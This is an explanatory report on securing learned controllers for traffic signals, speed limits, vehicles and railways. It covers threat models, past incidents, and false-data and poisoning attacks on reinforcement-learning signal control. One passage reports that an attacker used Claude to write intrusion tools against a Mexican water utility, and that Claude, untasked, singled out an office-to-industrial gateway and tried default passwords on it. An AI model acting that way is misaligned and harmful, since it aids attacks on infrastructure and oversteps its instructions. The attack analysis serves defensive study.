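# Cybersecurity of AI Controllers in Transport Infrastructure: Authentication, Encryption and Defences Against Data Poisoning

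## What is an AI controller, and what is it connected to?

An AI controller is a system whose control decisions come wholly or partly from a model learned from data. In transport, AI controllers set traffic signals, post speed limits on motorways, and steer automated vehicles or set their speed. They are part of operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. Because an AI controller takes in data over a network and acts on the physical world, someone who tampers with the data or the model can disturb traffic without physical access to a signal or vehicle. The cybersecurity of AI controllers aims to prevent such tampering and limit the harm when prevention fails.

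Most traffic signals contain no learned model. Fortune (2024) reported that more than half of the signals in the United States run to a fixed schedule, with no cameras or sensors to monitor congestion. Vehicle-actuated signals use detectors near the stop line to lengthen or end a green according to preset rules. Adaptive systems continually recalculate the timings of many junctions together. Sydney's SCATS system, described in NRMA's *Could AI control traffic lights*, does this using detector data. In all of these systems, engineers wrote the rule that turns measurements into timings, and other engineers can read it. In a learned controller, training produces the rule, which consists of thousands of numerical weights. The controller's behaviour depends on the data and rewards used in training, and nobody can check it by reading the weights.

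### One decision at a junction

Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, describe a complete learned controller for one junction in Cologne. They ran the controller in the traffic simulator SUMO. Four roads meet at the junction, and the signals control two incoming lanes on each, eight in all.

The controller needs a new measurement of the traffic every ten seconds. In this design, the measurement comes from radio messages that vehicles send to roadside equipment (vehicle-to-infrastructure, or V2I), though wire loops in the road, radar or cameras could also supply it. Software combines the messages into two numbers for each of the eight lanes: how many vehicles are queueing, and how long the first of them has waited. The controller therefore receives sixteen numbers. The designers divide queue lengths by 40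 vehicles and waiting times by 200 seconds to put them on a common scale, so a queue of 12 whose first vehicle has waited 50 seconds becomes 0.3 and 0.25.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the training method used here, the *state* is the true condition of the junction, and the *observation* is the part of it that reaches the controller. The sixteen numbers in the observation leave out much of the state, including which signal is currently green. They are also the controller's only source of information about the street, so if they are wrong, it will pick a signal that suits the reported traffic but may not suit the real traffic.

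The *action* is one of eight phases, each a set of traffic movements that can safely have a green light at the same time. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps observations to actions, here a small neural network that gives each phase a probability. If the chosen phase is already green, it stays green for the next ten seconds. Otherwise, the signals show yellow for three seconds before the chosen phase gets seven seconds of green.

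On a real street, the choice would be only a request to a conventional signal controller in a roadside cabinet. That controller switches the lamps and keeps to its own timing rules, while separate hardware blocks conflicting greens. Simulators often skip this step. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) notes that a simulated policy can usually jump from any phase to any other. Real signal programs forbid many of those jumps through minimum green times, clearance intervals and fixed sequences, and real controllers often run a countdown before a requested phase takes effect. Then the lamps change, some vehicles leave and others arrive, and ten seconds later the next set of sixteen numbers comes in.

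The *reward* is what shapes the policy during training. For each ten-second interval Saleh and colleagues compute

$$r_t = \frac{WT_{t-\Delta t} - WT_t}{200} + \frac{QL_{t-\Delta t} - QL_t}{40}$$

where $WT$ is the waiting time in seconds of the first vehicles in the eight lanes, added up, $QL$ is the total number of queueing vehicles, and $\Delta t$ is the ten-second interval. Suppose the waits fall from 300 to 220 seconds and the queues from 30 vehicles to 26. The reward is then 80/200 + 4/40, or 0.5. If the queues had grown, it could have been negative. Training starts with more or less arbitrary choices and adjusts the weights, over 100,000 simulated decisions, so that choices followed by higher reward become more likely. Later rewards count too, each step ahead at 99% of the one before, which lets the policy accept a short wait on one road for a larger gain soon after.

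After training, the designers freeze the weights and no longer use the reward. During training, a simulator can compute the reward from the true state. A controller that kept learning on the street would have to calculate its reward from sensor data or reports instead, quite possibly the same ones it acts on.

### How a new model reaches the road

A slower loop runs around this fast one, over weeks or months. The installation logs its measurements and decisions, and engineers use the logs to tune a simulator or to train or test a model, then install the result. They have reason to repeat this process because traffic changes, and models lose accuracy as incoming data move away from the data they learned from, a problem known as drift.

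The best-documented case is a learned controller that has set speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville since March 2024. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Every 30 seconds, the controller chooses a limit for each of 67 overhead gantries, using the same policy for all of them. The inputs for each gantry are speed and occupancy (the share of time a vehicle covers the sensor) from two radar units, plus the limit just chosen for the next gantry downstream. The output is a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The reward favours smooth slowing ahead of a queue and higher limits where traffic allows, and penalises a high limit in congestion. The radar data reach the controller through the software of the state's traffic management centre. The chosen limits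 return the same way and are checked against the operating rules before they appear on a sign.

The policy learned all this in simulation, with eight gantries on a seven-mile stretch. The team then tested it on a simulated copy of the full westbound route, and after that on live radar data with its output disconnected from the signs, before letting it control traffic. Later versions go through about a month of testing on live data at Vanderbilt University, then an acceptance test against the state's own software, before installation. By December 2024 the team had done this for 16 releases.

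This design used field data for testing and for adjusting the rules around the policy, but other designs train on it directly. In offline RL, the model learns entirely from a recorded dataset, as *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) explains. That avoids dangerous experiments on the road, but it limits what the model can learn about situations outside the recording and makes the model depend heavily on the quality of the log. *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams* (US Department of Transportation, 2026), a lesson from Nashville, recommends that model development ideally begin only once the sensors and data pipelines are producing reliable, consistent data. The advice was meant for faulty equipment, but it applies at least as well to deliberately falsified data, because a bad measurement that passes through the fast loop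 in ten seconds can stay in a log for months and then help to train the next model.

### The same loops in vehicles and on railways

In an automated vehicle the fast loop is much faster. Demontis and colleagues divide it into perception, planning and control. Cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) supply the observation, a policy plans the next move, and the control stage turns a decision such as "change lane" into steering and braking commands. In some designs the policy outputs those commands directly, and in newer "end-to-end" designs one model handles everything from raw sensor data to driving commands. Training might reward the policy for getting nearer the destination and penalise it for a collision. In the slower loop, the manufacturer trains the policy on recordings or in virtual environments and may update it from time to time.

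A learned rail traffic manager would observe train positions and expected delays. Its action would be to choose which train goes first at a junction, and its reward would be a reduction in total delay. These decisions are minutes apart, so a dispatcher has time to approve them. Every request also passes through the interlocking, a separate safety system that refuses conflicting routes, before the points move. The slower loop would draw on recorded train movements and past dispatcher decisions.

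### Where the parts sit on the network

Engineers often describe OT with the Purdue model, which ranks equipment by its distance from the physical process. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies use it in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) to show where AI appears. Their examples come from industry in general, and the right-hand column below applies the levels to traffic signals.

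| Purdue level | What it holds | In a signal network |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Road loops, radar, cameras, signal lamps |
| 1: local controllers | Automatic regulation of one process | The roadside signal controller, and sometimes the policy itself on a small computer beside it |
| 2: local supervisory | Oversight of one process | Screens and software for watching a junction or corridor |
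| 3: site-wide supervisory | Monitoring and support across an area | The traffic control centre, its central software and its logs |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office systems, data analysis | Planning, model training, suppliers' cloud services |

The Nashville controller fits best at level 3. According to CISA, predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3, while large language models stay in the business layers.

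Connections from private cars and cloud services fit the scheme badly. Cars that send V2I reports belong to private owners and sit on none of these levels, yet their messages can go almost directly into a control decision. Cloud services can connect levels that are far apart. For example, Miovision (2026), a Canadian supplier, sells a platform on which engineers review new timing plans and send them remotely to junction controllers, which links roughly level 4 to level 1. The slower loop needs a link like this whenever it delivers a new model.

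### What is running, and what exists only in simulation

The term "AI traffic lights" covers several kinds of system, and learned policies are the rarest. Miovision's product uses a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate timing plans and recombines the best, and an engineer approves the result. Google's Green Light, the subject of Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, suggests timings to city engineers, who often have good reasons to reject them. Tees Valley Combined Authority's *New technology to slash delays and boost bus reliability* (2025) announces an "AI-powered" adaptive system at 40% of eligible sites in the English region, but does not indicate that any policy is learned. In Beijing, an AI model has controlled signals at 19 junctions since 2026, according to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). It generates around 200 timing plans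 in 50 seconds and can lengthen a green by 1 to 15 seconds. It may well count as an AI controller, but the newspaper does not describe it as reinforcement learning, and there is no published evaluation against which to check the reported 19% fall in congestion.

RL has controlled real traffic signals in a few places. The British company VivaCity went live in Greater Manchester in 2020 and was controlling three neighbouring junctions by September, as Traffic Technology Today reported. The German research institute Fraunhofer tested RL signals in an earlier project. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Project KISLEK* calls this the first field use worldwide, though VivaCity's may have come first, and credits it with cutting travel times by about 10%. The follow-up project, on several connected junctions in Bremerhaven, ran until December 2025 in simulation only. Mirjalili (2026), in *AI-powered traffic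 lights trialled*, expects a trial north of Brisbane later in 2026 and describes it as Australia's first AI traffic light system.

The Nashville system is the largest of these deployments to use a learned policy. It made about 34 million decisions in its first six months. At gantries with the usual 70 mph maximum, signs showed the policy's choice unaltered about 98% of the time, though this fell to 86.5% in the eastbound rush hour. The estimated safety benefit has shrunk with more data. Zhang and colleagues reported a preliminary 26% fall in the crash rate, while US DOT's later *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) reports a 14% fall, from 18.4 to 15.8 crashes a month. Both are before-and-after comparisons that the project team helped produce, and the second uses data only up to December 2024.

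Most of the research has been tested only in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) is typical, and reports 46.3% less delay than fixed timing and 34.4% less than vehicle-actuated control. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) uses a more realistic signal layout and finds a reduction of 11 to 32% against actuated control. The advantage looks smaller on real roads. In Cambridge, VivaCity's own chief executive claimed only "similar journey times" for motor traffic compared with a well-tuned conventional system, as quoted by Connecting Cambridgeshire. These figures come from different junctions and baselines, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests some caution about any simulated percentage, including the damage figures in simulated attacks.

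### What security means for a controller

CISA defines security by three properties of information and the systems that hold it. *Confidentiality* means only authorised people can read the data. *Integrity* is the assurance that nobody has altered data or software since it was issued. *Availability* means the system and its data are there when someone needs them.

A junction controller needs correct data in time for its next decision, because vehicles keep arriving and data that are a minute late describe traffic that has already moved on. Confidentiality matters less here than in an office, where it often comes first because a leak from a payroll server would be worse than an hour's outage. Anyone on the pavement can count the vehicles in a queue, although data on the movements of an identifiable car are more sensitive.

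A controller can perform much worse when its actions come late, even if every measurement is correct. Al Rafi and colleagues trained policies in one simulator and ran them in a second that represented the real street, adding one defect at a time: noisy or failed sensors, a shorter detection zone, altered driving behaviour, restricted phase changes, or a delay of 20 to 60 seconds before a chosen phase took effect. The delay raised travel times more than any other defect. Delays that long come from signal countdowns, and a security check normally takes a tiny fraction of a second, so this result is not an argument against security checks.

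This report refers repeatedly to three basic tools. Authentication proves who sent a message or who is logging in. Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the key. A digital signature is a value made with a private key and checked with a public one. It shows where a message or file came from and that nobody has changed it since. Encryption protects confidentiality and the other two protect integrity, but none of them can make a message arrive on time.

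## Who could attack one, by what routes, and what has happened so far?

How much authentication or encryption a road agency needs depends on who might attack its controllers and what those attackers can reach. A threat model lists plausible attackers with their goals, access and knowledge. Apart from the column on knowledge of the AI model, the threat model below would apply equally to a conventional signal network.

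| Attacker | Goal | Access | Knowledge of the model | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish driver | A quicker green or an emptier road | Their own car's radio unit, or a phone | None, but they can watch how the signals respond | Longer waits for other people at a few junctions |
| Vandal | Amusement or attention | Cheap radio equipment, factory passwords, an unlocked cabinet | None | Brief stoppages, false messages on signs |
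| Criminal | Ransom, or data to sell | The agency's office network, and from there the control centre | Usually none, and a ransom demand does not need any | Signals or ticketing out of service for days or weeks |
| Insider | A grievance or a bribe | A legitimate login to the control centre, its logs or the training systems | Partial to complete | Altered timings or training data that look like routine work |
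| Supplier | Seldom malicious; more often careless, or the victim of a break-in | Model files, training code, updates, remote maintenance | Complete | The same flaw or backdoor at every customer |
| State | Disruption in a crisis, or surveillance | Any of the above, with the time and money to combine them | Complete, if it steals the model | Disruption at many sites at once, perhaps alongside another attack |

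These attackers are harder to tell apart in an investigation than in the table. A bored teenager and a foreign agent could use the same equipment to stop a train by radio. An agency usually knows much more about its own entry points than about an attacker's motives, so the access column is the most useful one for planning defences.

### Routes in

The entry points lie along the path of the data, starting with the sensors. The security company IOActive (2014) published flaws in traffic-control devices and warned that an attacker could use them to lengthen or shorten a green light, or to keep a light red. One of the devices was a wireless vehicle detector in the road surface. Its radio protocol had no protection, and IOActive's researcher Cesar Cerrudo took full control of the detector. Updating the software on some of these detectors requires physical access, which is impossible once they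 are under the asphalt.

Another route is through the on-board units in vehicles, which broadcast each car's position and speed. The car's owner has physical access to the unit, so they can tamper with it without breaking into anything the road agency owns. A compromised unit can report imaginary vehicles anywhere within radio range, roughly the last 300 metres of an approach, whereas a compromised detector at the stop line can only invent or hide vehicles at that one spot.

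Roadside units receive these reports and tell vehicles when the lights will change. Someone who controlled one could falsify every report at its junction and send false signal timings to approaching cars. The last entry point on the street is the signal cabinet, which gives an intruder the most power because they can remove the hardware that blocks conflicting green lights. However, they have to open it in full view of the road.

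Attacks through detectors and on-board units are indirect. The attacker falsifies part of the input, and the controller computes bad timings from it. A direct attack changes the timings themselves. A field test in Michigan showed that this can be done by radio, although researchers often treat direct attacks as less realistic on the grounds that they require opening the cabinet.

An attacker could also enter through the control-centre network behind the street equipment, where one login may give access to every junction in a city. An intruder in Nashville's traffic management centre, for example, could alter the data the policy receives and what drivers see.

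The remaining entry points are in the slower loop that produces new models. An intruder who altered the stored training data would cause no visible trouble until somebody trained the next model on it. A model supplier could unknowingly pass on a corrupted model. The update server is the most valuable of the three to an attacker, because whoever controls it could replace the model at every junction it serves.

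### Attacks on the model itself

An ordinary hacker could use any of these routes. But some attacks exploit how a model learns or how it responds to unusual inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks on predictive models into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. In one demonstration, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, and an image classifier misread signs that a person could easily read. A poisoning attack takes place during training, when the attacker controls some of the data, the model's parameters or the training code. Privacy attacks extract information, such as how the model works or whether a particular person's record was in the training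 data.

A false-data attack on a learned controller is an unusual kind of evasion attack. Evasion research usually requires the altered input to stay close to the original so that nobody notices the change, but a car that reports ten vehicles where there are none changes the input a lot. The same report would fool an adaptive system with hand-written rules just as easily. Data poisoning and backdoors are both classed as poisoning. Backdoors are harder to use than other kinds because the attacker normally needs to control the training data, to plant the trigger, and then the live input, to present it. At a junction, that could mean breaking into the log store and later driving past with a modified on-board unit.

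For a signal controller, privacy attacks matter mostly as preparation for other attacks. Vassilev and colleagues call an attacker *white-box* if they know the model and its training data in full, *black-box* if they can at most submit inputs and see the outputs, and *gray-box* if they fall anywhere in between. An attacker who builds a working copy of the model from its responses can test attacks on the copy, which brings them much closer to white-box knowledge.

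According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box evasion attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A junction controller that decides every ten seconds makes 1,000 decisions in under three hours, and anyone can see its outputs by watching the traffic lights. The comparison is loose, because a cloud classifier responds to any input a customer sends, whereas an attacker at a junction first has to get false reports accepted and cannot set the real traffic to zero between attempts.

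The taxonomy also groups attacks by whether they harm availability, integrity or privacy. One availability attack, the energy-latency attack, is specific to machine learning. It uses inputs that make a neural network compute for longer than usual. This seems unlikely to matter at a junction, but it could in an automated vehicle.

Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional break-ins out of their taxonomy, though they point out that AI systems are exposed to them too. Almost every recorded incident in transport has been a conventional break-in.

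### A signal network in Michigan

The best-documented case is a test on public roads. In *Green Lights Forever*, Ghena, Beyer and colleagues (2014) examined a Michigan road agency's network of just under 100 traffic signals, with the agency's cooperation. The signals were too spread out to connect by cable, so radios passed data from junction to junction and on to a central server.

The radios did not encrypt anything, and both they and the network switches still had their factory usernames and passwords. In some cases the agency had no choice. The configuration software for one type of radio worked only with the factory password. The manufacturer had published the password for the controller's configuration files online, and nobody could change it. The controllers accepted remote commands without authentication and ran old software with a debugging interface left open. The vendor had fixed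 that flaw but left the fix out of its update notes, and the team learned of it only by asking.

The team used a radio of the same make to join the network through a junction more than half a mile away, then reached the controller at another junction. All the junctions shared one private network, so access through one was enough to send commands to any of them. The team then changed the lights at a T-junction on command. MIT Technology Review's *Researchers Hack Into Michigan's Traffic Lights* (2014) puts the number of hacked lights at nearly 100, but that is the size of the network, and the team demonstrated the attack at one junction. The magazine added that more than 40 states were using such systems.

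The radio links were not encrypted, and the devices lacked proper authentication. The controllers combined detector data with timings that engineers had programmed, and used no learned model.

The malfunction management unit, a hardware safeguard against conflicting greens, kept the attacks from being much worse. It is a circuit board whose physical wiring defines which lights may be on together. If the controller commands any other combination, or a yellow that is too short, the unit overrides it and sets the lights flashing.

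An attacker could still cause disruption in two ways. The first was to trip the unit on purpose. A technician has to visit the cabinet to reset it, so a remote attacker could disable junctions faster than the agency could repair them, although everyone would notice. The second was to stay within the permitted combinations but use bad timings, for example by putting neighbouring junctions out of step. Ghena and colleagues expected this to look like a poorly managed road network and to be far harder to detect. To suggest the scale, they cite the city of Boston's estimate that better timings at 60 junctions would save $1.2 million a year. A manipulated AI controller would probably also do harm through bad timings, since the safety hardware would accept every phase it selected.

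When the team reported the flaws, the controller's vendor replied that it followed the accepted industry standard, and that "it is that standard which does not include security." The Federal Highway Administration, however, alerted state transport departments to the paper the same month it appeared, in a *Cyber Security Advisory* (2014) that set out known ways to harden the link between control centres and roadside equipment.

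### Trains stopped by radio

Polish trains have a "radio-stop" function that applies the emergency brake when the cab radio receives a particular signal. Over the last weekend of August 2023, people broadcast that signal without authority in several parts of the country. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) reports delays to more than 20 services in West Pomerania on the Friday night and three more broadcasts in the north-eastern province of Podlaskie on the Sunday morning. *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* adds four more regions, and Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reports that nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed in total.

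The signal used to stop the Polish trains had neither encryption nor authentication, so anyone with a suitable transmitter could send it. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher quoted in *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains* (Schneier, 2023), said that railway forums and YouTube videos had described the method for years. No part of the process used a learned model, and it involved hardly any computing.

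Authentication was the protection that mattered here, because the attackers needed the trains to accept a command from an unauthorised sender. Encryption alone would have done little, since they did not need to read anything secret. The journalist Ingram noted at the time that Poland's transport agency planned to replace nearly all of the old radios by 2025 with a cellular system that has both protections.

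The motive is still disputed. Some of the broadcasts came with the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin, and a deputy interior minister saw them as an attempt to destabilise the country before an election. The Polish security website Niebezpiecznik called the incidents pranks and objected to the word "cyberattack" because nobody had broken into a system. Police arrested two men in Białystok, aged 24 and 29, one of them a serving police officer. The incidents could therefore go in the table under vandal, state or possibly insider. The rail operator said that passengers had been in no danger. A false command that can only stop a train is much less dangerous than one that could release its brakes or clear it into an occupied section, but it can still paralyse a network.

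American freight trains have a similar weakness, which a CISA advisory made widely known in July 2025. A device on the last car reports brake pressure to the locomotive by radio and applies the rear brakes on the locomotive's command. The link protects its messages with a checksum, a number calculated from each message's contents. A checksum catches transmission errors but does not authenticate the sender, because anyone who knows the formula can calculate a correct one. According to CISA, an attacker could send their own brake commands and bring a train to a sudden stop, or could cause the brakes to fail. CISA knew of no such attacks. Here too, the system lacked authentication and did not use a learned model.

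In 2023, a cyberattack in Olsztyn, a city in northern Poland, put the "intelligent traffic control system" and the ticket sales system out of action for several weeks. CERT Poland, the national incident-response team, ranked it as the year's most serious transport incident up to late August, according to Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions*. It is unclear how the attackers got in or whether any part of the system had learned its behaviour from data. The long outage of both traffic control and ticketing suggests a general attack on the city's computers, which would have worked equally well however the signals were controlled.

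### Has anyone attacked the machine learning?

None of these attacks depended on a learned model, except possibly the one in Olsztyn. The weaknesses were factory passwords, open radio links and commands that anyone could issue. Older attacks fit this pattern too, such as one in which an intruder changed an electronic road sign in Austin, Texas, to warn drivers of zombies.

Navigation apps come closest to being an exception. In separate demonstrations before 2018, people sent false locations to Google's and Waze's services, and one demonstration produced traffic jams that existed only on Waze's map. The false data did not feed any traffic signals, but the same method of joining as an ordinary user and sending false reports would work against a controller that relies on reports from vehicles.

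This record supports only limited conclusions. Very few learned controllers were on the road before 2024, so for most of the period covered there was almost nothing to attack. The public cases are also a small and probably unrepresentative sample. CERT Poland counted 28 successful intrusions and 72 attempts in the country's transport sector between January and late August 2023, and few of those are publicly known in any detail. Austin commissioned a security audit of its traffic signals in 2011 and kept the results confidential. The Michigan agency asked to remain anonymous.

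Some attacks are also more likely to be discovered than others. Staff would notice a stopped train or a control centre outage within minutes. If someone fed a junction's controller slightly false queue lengths, rush-hour congestion would get worse, but an engineer would have little reason to suspect an attacker. A lack of known false-data attacks is therefore weaker evidence that none have happened than a lack of known ransom demands would be.

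Attackers have exploited learned systems in other industries, which have more experience with them. Vassilev and colleagues describe campaigns in which spammers sent millions of emails to Gmail to corrupt its spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. Someone submitted many near-identical samples of one kind of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that shares and classifies suspicious files, causing it to misclassify that family. Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in less than a day. In each case the system kept learning from material that strangers could supply. The controllers in Cologne and Nashville are less exposed to this because they learned in simulation, but a controller that retrained itself on reports from passing cars would be vulnerable in much the same way as Gmail's filter.

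Evasion has also happened outside the laboratory, mostly by simple means. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps, for example by wearing masks or holding up pictures of someone else. A study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords) examined 4,600 pages that the detector could not classify confidently, and found 100 that attackers had altered to deceive it. They had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods common in research papers. An attacker at a junction may likewise need only to report a false long queue and watch how the controller responds.

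Known incidents in transport exploited ordinary weaknesses, which is a good reason to fix those weaknesses first. But past incidents are a poor guide to future attacks on a city that installs learned controllers. The same weaknesses would also give attackers a natural way to reach the model. Anyone who had joined a network like Michigan's could reach the vehicle detectors that report over it, and might also reach the logs that engineers later use for training.

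### What AI tools change for the attacker

Attackers can also use AI. The most detailed public account of this near industrial equipment is *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial network security company Dragos. It describes an intrusion at a water utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico, part of a campaign against Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker, who remains unidentified, used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data.

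Dragos examined more than 350 files from the operation, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. The largest, a 17,000-line program, had 49 modules for tasks such as collecting passwords and moving between machines. Claude revised it throughout the intrusion as parts failed. A separate tool for controlling compromised computers went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. None of the techniques was new. Dragos concluded that AI cut the time needed to build tools from days or weeks to hours.

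The attacker broke into the utility's office network in January 2026, apparently without any interest in OT. While surveying that network, Claude found a server that linked the office systems to the industrial ones and identified it as a valuable target, although nobody had told it to look for one. It noted that a single password protected the server's login page. It then researched the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of factory passwords and others specific to the utility, and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the OT.

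The time saved is Dragos's own estimate, as there was no comparable intrusion by unaided humans to measure it against. The company also has a commercial interest in the network monitoring it recommends. Its account is still more restrained than some of the commentary. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* quotes the head of another security firm, who said that AI was lowering the barrier to entry "almost to zero", although the attackers in Monterrey did not get from the office network to the pumps.

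How much AI helps an attacker depends on what made the attack difficult. Stopping a Polish train in 2023 already took almost no money or effort, so AI could hardly have made it easier. The Michigan test required a radio that the manufacturer does not normally sell to the public, a position within range of the network, and a good deal of work on undocumented protocols. AI could take over only the protocol work. It probably makes the largest difference to criminals who break into a city's office network for money and know nothing about traffic signals. They might once have passed over the server that connects to the control centre, but with AI tools like those used in Monterrey, they may find it within hours.

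In the Mexican case, the attacker used AI systems as tools and did not target a model. In intrusions up to early 2026, Dragos had not seen AI contribute any new technique specific to industrial equipment, nor had it seen any autonomous attack that disrupted infrastructure. It expects better models to weaken defences that rely on prevention alone.

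## What happens when the inputs are false?

The learned controller in Cologne receives sixteen numbers every ten seconds and has no other information about the street. An attacker who can change a few of those numbers can therefore change the lights without access to the model.

Suppose each of the two northern lanes has a queue of 12 vehicles and each of the two eastern lanes has a queue of 16. The policy was rewarded in training for clearing long queues, so with correct counts it will probably give the eastern lanes the green light. If someone adds ten false vehicles to each northern count, the policy receives 22 for each northern lane and 16 for each eastern lane, and will probably choose the northern lanes instead. The software has no fault, the weights are intact, and the choice is reasonable given the false counts.

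The lights then give the green to the shorter real queue, the longer one grows, and the next decision starts from a worse position. A green light also cannot clear the imaginary queue, because the attacker can keep adding ten to however many real vehicles remain.

We can write the reported measurements $\tilde{o}$ as the true ones plus an error:

$$\tilde{o} = o + \delta, \qquad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon_i$$

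The policy acts on the falsified observation $\tilde{o}$, while the traffic develops from the true state. The attacker's budget, $\varepsilon_i$, is the largest error they can introduce into measurement $i$, and it is zero for measurements they cannot alter. The Cologne controller divides queue lengths by 40, so ten invented vehicles in a lane produce an error of 0.25, and twenty produce an error of 0.5.

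### What limits the error

Some of the limits are physical; for example, a queue cannot be longer than its lane. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) describes an American signal system that allows 6.56 metres for each queueing vehicle. At that spacing, the 300 metres within radio range hold about 45 vehicles per lane.

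Queues also cannot grow faster than vehicles arrive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Joint Control of Traffic Light Signaling* (2023), which uses the same simulated Cologne junction, reports traffic of 2,015 vehicles an hour, or between five and six every ten seconds across all four roads. Twenty invented vehicles in each of two lanes equal about 70 seconds of arrivals at the whole junction.

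The attacker's access sets other limits. Saleh and colleagues studied an attack by a single compromised vehicle or roadside transmitter on the northern approach. It can add fake vehicles there but cannot erase real ones or alter reports from the other three roads. Saleh and colleagues also keep the waiting times unchanged, so the attack changes only two of the sixteen numbers and can only increase them. They call an error within these limits *realisable*.

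Their definition covers the size, direction and place of the error but not how quickly it appears. All forty imaginary vehicles may therefore appear within one ten-second interval, faster than real traffic could arrive at this junction. Saleh and colleagues leave checks on queue growth to later work. Such a check would reduce the budget but would not stop the attack.

The number of senders the attack needs is also unclear. If the roadside software accepts one summary report per approach, one compromised unit is enough. If it counts individual cars, the attacker has to impersonate many cars at once (a Sybil attack), and Saleh and colleagues do not claim that one authenticated vehicle could do this.

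### One false reporter and a conventional optimiser

Chen and colleagues examined the Intelligent Traffic Signal System (I-SIG), sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. Its developers had tested it at real junctions in Anthem, Arizona, and Palo Alto, California. I-SIG contains no learned model. Equipped vehicles broadcast their position and speed, the software estimates when each will reach the stop line, and an algorithm searches for the green times that minimise the total delay of all vehicles present, usually more than 100.

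The attacker had one car, which could be parked at a nearby petrol station. Its messages carried valid signatures and its true identity, but gave a false position and speed. I-SIG accepts only positions inside the mapped area of the junction, and the signal hardware enforces minimum and maximum green times. Within those limits, the car could add one imaginary arrival to any of eight traffic movements, due at any second from 0 to 130 seconds ahead. That makes 1,048 possible false reports for each decision. Chen and colleagues tried them all on 873 snapshots of simulated traffic.

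The most damaging false report raised the total delay in 99.9% of the snapshots, by 68.1% on average, even though it came from only one vehicle among more than a hundred. It had this effect because I-SIG planned only two stages ahead by default, so each movement got one green in the plan, and that green had to serve every vehicle on its list. A single car reported as arriving very late lengthened its own green and delayed all the greens that followed. When Chen and colleagues let the algorithm plan five stages ahead, it could leave the late car for the next round, and the average increase fell to 11.5%.

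The developers had a good reason for choosing two stages. A plan has to be ready within about five to seven seconds, and planning three stages took the roadside computer more than three seconds. In normal traffic, the two-stage plan caused only 6.5% more delay than the five-stage one. But planning only two stages also unintentionally gave a single false report a great deal of influence.

A second weakness came from estimation. I-SIG works poorly when fewer than about 95% of vehicles have radios, and the US Department of Transportation expected it to take 25 to 30 years to reach that share. In the meantime, the software estimates the positions of vehicles without radios. It finds the stopped radio-equipped vehicle farthest from the stop line and treats the lane as full of queueing vehicles up to that point. One car that falsely reports that it is stopped at the far end of an empty lane can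 therefore make the software estimate a full queue.

Chen and colleagues then simulated continuous, hour-long attacks on a real junction, using traffic volumes they had counted from video. With five-stage planning and only some vehicles equipped, false queues raised the total delay by 133% to 193%. The left-turn lanes overflowed and blocked the lanes beside them. In one run, 22% of the vehicles on the worst approach took more than seven minutes to complete a trip that normally took half a minute. Five-stage planning had nearly eliminated the first weakness, but it made this one worse because it allowed the algorithm to postpone the same waiting vehicles repeatedly. With two-stage planning, the delay rose by only 46% to 64%.

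The study's best-known figure is that the attack made delay 23.4% higher than if the city had never installed I-SIG. Field tests had found that the system cut delay by 26.6%, to 73.4% of its old level. If an attack then raises that delay by 68.1%, the result is 0.734 × 1.681, or 1.234 times the original. This calculation combines a benefit that other people measured on real roads with a worst case from simulated snapshots of a generic junction. The attack's effect is fairly well supported, since the hour-long simulation of the real junction gave a similar increase of 66.7% when all vehicles had radios. The comparison with no system is weaker, because Chen and colleagues never simulated a junction without I-SIG.

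### Inventing a queue for a learned controller

Saleh and colleagues asked how much an attacker would need to know to do something similar to an RL controller. They measured the mean waiting time accumulated by the vehicles present in the simulated network, which was 5.3 seconds without an attack.

The study's main attacker could observe only the traffic on their own approach and the current signal phase. From two runs of normal traffic, the attacker trained an imitation of the controller that predicted its next phase. The imitation was right 79% of the time, compared with 99% for one trained on all four approaches. The attacker then used it to work out which false queue lengths would make the real controller depart from its normal choice. The mean wait rose to 15.4 seconds with up to ten invented vehicles per attacked lane, and to 27.2 seconds with up to twenty.

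Saleh and colleagues also tried attackers who knew more and attackers who knew less.

| Attacker | Mean wait, up to 10 invented vehicles per lane | Mean wait, up to 20 per lane |
|---|---|---|
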